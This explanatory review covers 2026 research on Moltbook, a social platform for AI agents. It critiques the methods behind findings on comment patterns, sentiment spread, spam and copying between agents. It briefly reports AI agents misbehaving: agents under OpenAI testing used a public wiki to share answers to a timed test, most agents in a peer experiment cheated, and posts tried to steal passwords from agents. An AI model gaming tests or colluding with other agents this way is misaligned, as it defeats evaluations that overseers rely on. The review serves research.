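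The two sites differ in how upvotes increase with comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on average, compared with about six times as many on Moltbook (10^0.79 = 6.2). De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, the age of the post or contentious content could explain the gap, and none of them did.

In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels, however many comments there were.

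### Comments that get no answer

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) used records from Reddit itself. It matched the two sites by age, comparing Moltbook's first six months with Reddit from January to July 2008, just after Reddit let users create their own forums.

Di Ciocco and colleagues then counted the patterns of comments within groups of three users. The pattern in which one agent comments on two others, who neither reply nor comment on each other, was more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Nearly all the other patterns, including those with replies in both directions, were more common on Reddit. They call Moltbook's exchange "broadcast-like", which here refers to one-way contact, since Moltbook doesn't deliver each comment to every agent.

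This count gives great weight to the busiest commenters. An agent that comments on 100 authors who never reply to it or interact with each other creates 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 such groups of three. On Moltbook, 25% of users commented, averaging 390 comments each, compared with 41% of users and an average of 62 on Reddit. A small number of very active accounts may therefore account for much of the difference. Repeating the count without the top 1% of commenters would show how ordinary agents behave. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also found that agents rarely returned a comment, with reciprocity 23 times lower than in human social networks.

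Moltbook's forums were also less distinct than Reddit's. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped forums that shared many users and measured how similar in meaning the post titles were within each group. On Reddit, the average similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.34 when they shuffled the forums among the groups. On Moltbook, it was 0.43, compared with 0.35 after shuffling. Reddit users tended to visit related forums, while agents' choice of forums depended much less on topic. The content of Moltbook's forums also drifted away from their names over the six months.

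In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence, that hub-dominated threads prevent collective behaviour from emerging. They treated everyone who wrote in a thread within an hour as a group, and scored each group from near 0 (one hub dominates) to 1 (all members are equal). Moltbook groups averaged 0.41, while groups of conference attendees, whose badges recorded who stood near whom, averaged 0.69.

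But the score depends on how many discussions each member joins across the platform, not on what happens within a discussion. If Ada takes part in ten discussions and Ben and Cleo only in this one, the group scores 0.25, even if all three write equally often. If none of them joins any other discussion, the group scores 1, even if Ben and Cleo comment on Ada's post and ignore each other. The size of the gap also depends on which human groups are used for comparison. Reddit threads scored 0.52, so Moltbook's gap with Reddit is less than half its gap with the conference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the agents.

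Their own simulation also gives some reason to doubt that a lack of group discussion stops norms from spreading. When 5% of the simulated agents started with a norm, it reached about 91% through contact in pairs, but under 2% in groups of three, where agents adopted it only if most of the group had.

### Negative posts and favourite forums

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, asked whether negativity spreads among agents. They had a small language model label each text as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. The next table shows the labels of the replies.

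| Message answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Neutral | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Positive | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| Negative, with reply labels shuffled | 20% | 54% | 27% |

Replies to negative messages are more often negative and less often positive than replies picked at random, so negativity seems to carry over to some extent, though in under a third of replies. Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralise negativity, because most replies to negative messages are neutral. But the last row suggests that these replies are neutral about as often as replies picked at random, because agents write neutral comments about half the time whatever they answer.

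They found no sign that the mood of posts predicted the next day's comments better than the same day's, since the two correlations were almost equal (0.54 and 0.55). This rules out a strong delayed effect but not a weaker one. They analysed no human data, so the contrast with people rests on earlier research.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents have stable interests. The researchers trained recommendation algorithms on nine weeks of activity and predicted which new forums each agent would use in the tenth. A list of the ten most popular forums contained 2.3% of the agents' actual choices on average. Four algorithms that modelled individual tastes found only 0.6–1.5%, and the agents' profile descriptions were almost useless for prediction. The researchers suggest that agents lack strong preferences because many share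 a model, their owners don't have to give them any interests, and they keep little memory between sessions.

However, the test left out every forum an agent had already used, so it can't detect a strong habit such as always returning to the same two forums. Moltbook agents concentrate their comments on even fewer forums than Reddit users do, according to Di Ciocco and colleagues. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it relies on published results for products such as books and films.

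### Five datasets, different numbers of comments

These studies downloaded overlapping parts of Moltbook, and their totals differ in ways that affect the findings.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | 4.19 million | 19.62 million | Published results on Reddit and Twitter |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January–31 July | 3.25 million | 17.75 million | Reddit in 2008 |
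| Lu and colleagues | January–March | 2.36 million | 3.16 million | A conference, company email, co-authors, Reddit and Stack Overflow |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | 27 January–6 May | 2.89 million | 1.48 million | Earlier research on emotions online |
| Li and colleagues | 27 January–30 March | 2.40 million | 0.99 million | Published tests of recommendation algorithms |

The datasets of Lu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues cover nearly the same posts, but one has three times as many comments as the other. The smaller dataset comes from the same public archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used. If that archive is more likely to include comments on some kinds of post than on others, the extra attention to negative posts could be partly an artefact of that uneven coverage.

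The share of posts without an answer is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues put it at 93.5%, but Moltbook's own comment counts, which De Marzo and colleagues used, show at least one comment on 44% of posts through early October, excluding those flooded with spam. For both figures to be right, about 94% of the posts after March would need to have comments. More likely, the 93.5% figure reflects missing data or a different quantity. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* cites an early study in which over 93% of *comments* received no reply, which is much less surprising.

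### Owners and spammers

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents soon after its launch, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may have nearly identical instructions, so they don't count as independent cases. Even an agent that runs unattended follows its owner's wishes, because the owner's configuration files set its personality, beliefs and rules for posting (*When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs, 2026). People can also post directly through an agent's account.

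Li tried to tell unattended agents from those that people prompt by hand, using the regularity of their posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified 9,838 agents with at least five posts, using data from Moltbook's first two weeks. About 15% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as a sign of autonomy, 55% scored above 1, which Li reads as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

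Timing does not always distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. A person's script that posts an advertisement every four hours looks autonomous. An agent that visits every four hours and posts on a random quarter of its visits scores √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87, in the unclear range. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours after a security breach during those two weeks. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, for a score of 1.02, so the shutdown alone could make it look human-influenced unless Li left that gap out.

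Li's main check uses the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This shows that irregular agents tend to have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Still, Li's evidence undermines the most dramatic early stories, in which agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Of six such themes, four began with irregular accounts or faded sharply after the restart, one followed suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

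Spam distorts the totals even more. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened and 0.5% afterwards. 10a Labs found two campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. In data covering eight months, De Marzo and colleagues excluded the 0.8% of posts that spammers had flooded, which held about half of all stored comments. Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of agents as likely puppets for showing at least one suspicious sign, such as several posts less than a second apart, but only 37% showed two. A study that keeps all the comments may therefore measure a few spammers' programs as much as the behaviour of ordinary agents.

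### When two agents post alike

Suppose Ada's agent visits Moltbook at 9:00 and writes about forgetting everything between sessions, and Ben's agent writes nearly the same thing at 11:00. Ben's agent may have picked up the idea from Ada's. But the posts could also be similar even if Ben's agent never opened the first one, because both agents may run on the same model, and both had just fetched the same instructions, which may have suggested writing about memory.

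With many agents, this can look like a cascade. If 1,000 agents each visit every four hours on their own schedules, and a new suggestion in the instructions leads 30% of them to write about forgetting, about 75 such posts appear every hour until 300 agents have posted. In the public record, one agent appears to have started a theme that hundreds took up, although no agent influenced another.

Hiding Ada's post from a random half of the agents would test its influence. If 36% of the agents who could see the post wrote about forgetting, compared with 30% of the others, being able to see it added six percentage points. Outside researchers can't run this test on Moltbook. Li and colleagues point out that they can't record what an agent was shown, only what it wrote.

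Another live case provides better information. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and began to leave one another answers to a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 5,929 edits under 1,201 names. Agents had only two places to look, the page they were editing and a list of recent edits, so the researchers could reconstruct what each could have seen. They described the choice between two ways of writing something, A and B, as

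P(A) = a + (1 − a − b) × r

Here *r* is the share of A among the uses on the page, *a* is how often an agent writes A when it sees only B, and *b* is how often it writes B when it sees only A. Agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, so *a* = 0.14 for capitals. If *b* were also 0.14 and 80% of the uses on the page were in capitals, an agent would write capitals with probability 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 72%.

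When the page and the recent edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. A habit shared by all the agents can't explain why they wrote differently on different pages, so this is good evidence of copying. It isn't conclusive, because agents on the same page were often doing the same task, and the wiki didn't record what they read.

The wiki study also shows that a human-looking curve is weak evidence about what caused it. A simple program reproduced the way a few pages attracted many agents, without using popularity, taste or judgement of quality. In the program, newcomers either start a page or pick a random line from the last 100 edits.

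A controlled experiment can directly record whether agents read a peer's messages. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned each team of agents a silent, honest or deviant peer. In teams that mixed several models, 60% of agents cheated with a silent peer and 72% with a deviant one. Agents running on GPT never read the peer's message, because they submitted their work as soon as it passed the tests. Without a record of what they read, they might have seemed to resist the deviant peer's influence.

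The same caution applies to findings that agents on Moltbook don't influence each other. Ben chaabane and colleagues cite *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) as evidence that the platform's agents interact without developing stable influence or a shared memory. This could be because agents ignore what others write, forget it before their next visit, or never see it, and each cause would call for a different change to the platform.

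### What only a live platform can test, and what only a testbed can

Moltbook shows what happens when thousands of people deploy agents for their own purposes, including some that a researcher wouldn't have thought of. In a sample of 228,684 posts, 10a Labs found 3,378 with explicitly malicious content, such as attempts to steal passwords. These posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about how to run agents. A testbed, by contrast, contains only the attacks that its designer includes or its agents come up with.

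Researchers can also use a live platform to see which patterns last. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a simple power law, a curve common in studies of online activity. Over eight months, the power law stopped fitting the data, but the unusual relation between upvotes and comments persisted. Researchers running only a short simulation could easily have concluded that the power law was permanent.

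In a testbed, researchers can change one thing and rerun the simulation with everything else the same. Lu and colleagues did this with 22 models, assigning agents to discussion groups and asking them to consider a new norm for technical discussions. Under the same conditions, almost no GLM-5 agents adopted the norm, while almost all GPT-5.4 agents did. Researchers can't make this comparison from Moltbook's public data because the models are mostly unknown. Baumann and Starnini showed one model the same post with different numbers of contacts sharing it, to measure how that number affected the model's response. Researchers can't measure this effect from Moltbook's data either, because a post with many upvotes may also be a better post.

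Meta, which operates Moltbook, could combine the two approaches. Its servers send each agent the posts it requests, so Meta could log which posts each agent received and randomise the order of some feeds. Researchers could then estimate the effect of seeing a post, even without knowing the agent's model or instructions.
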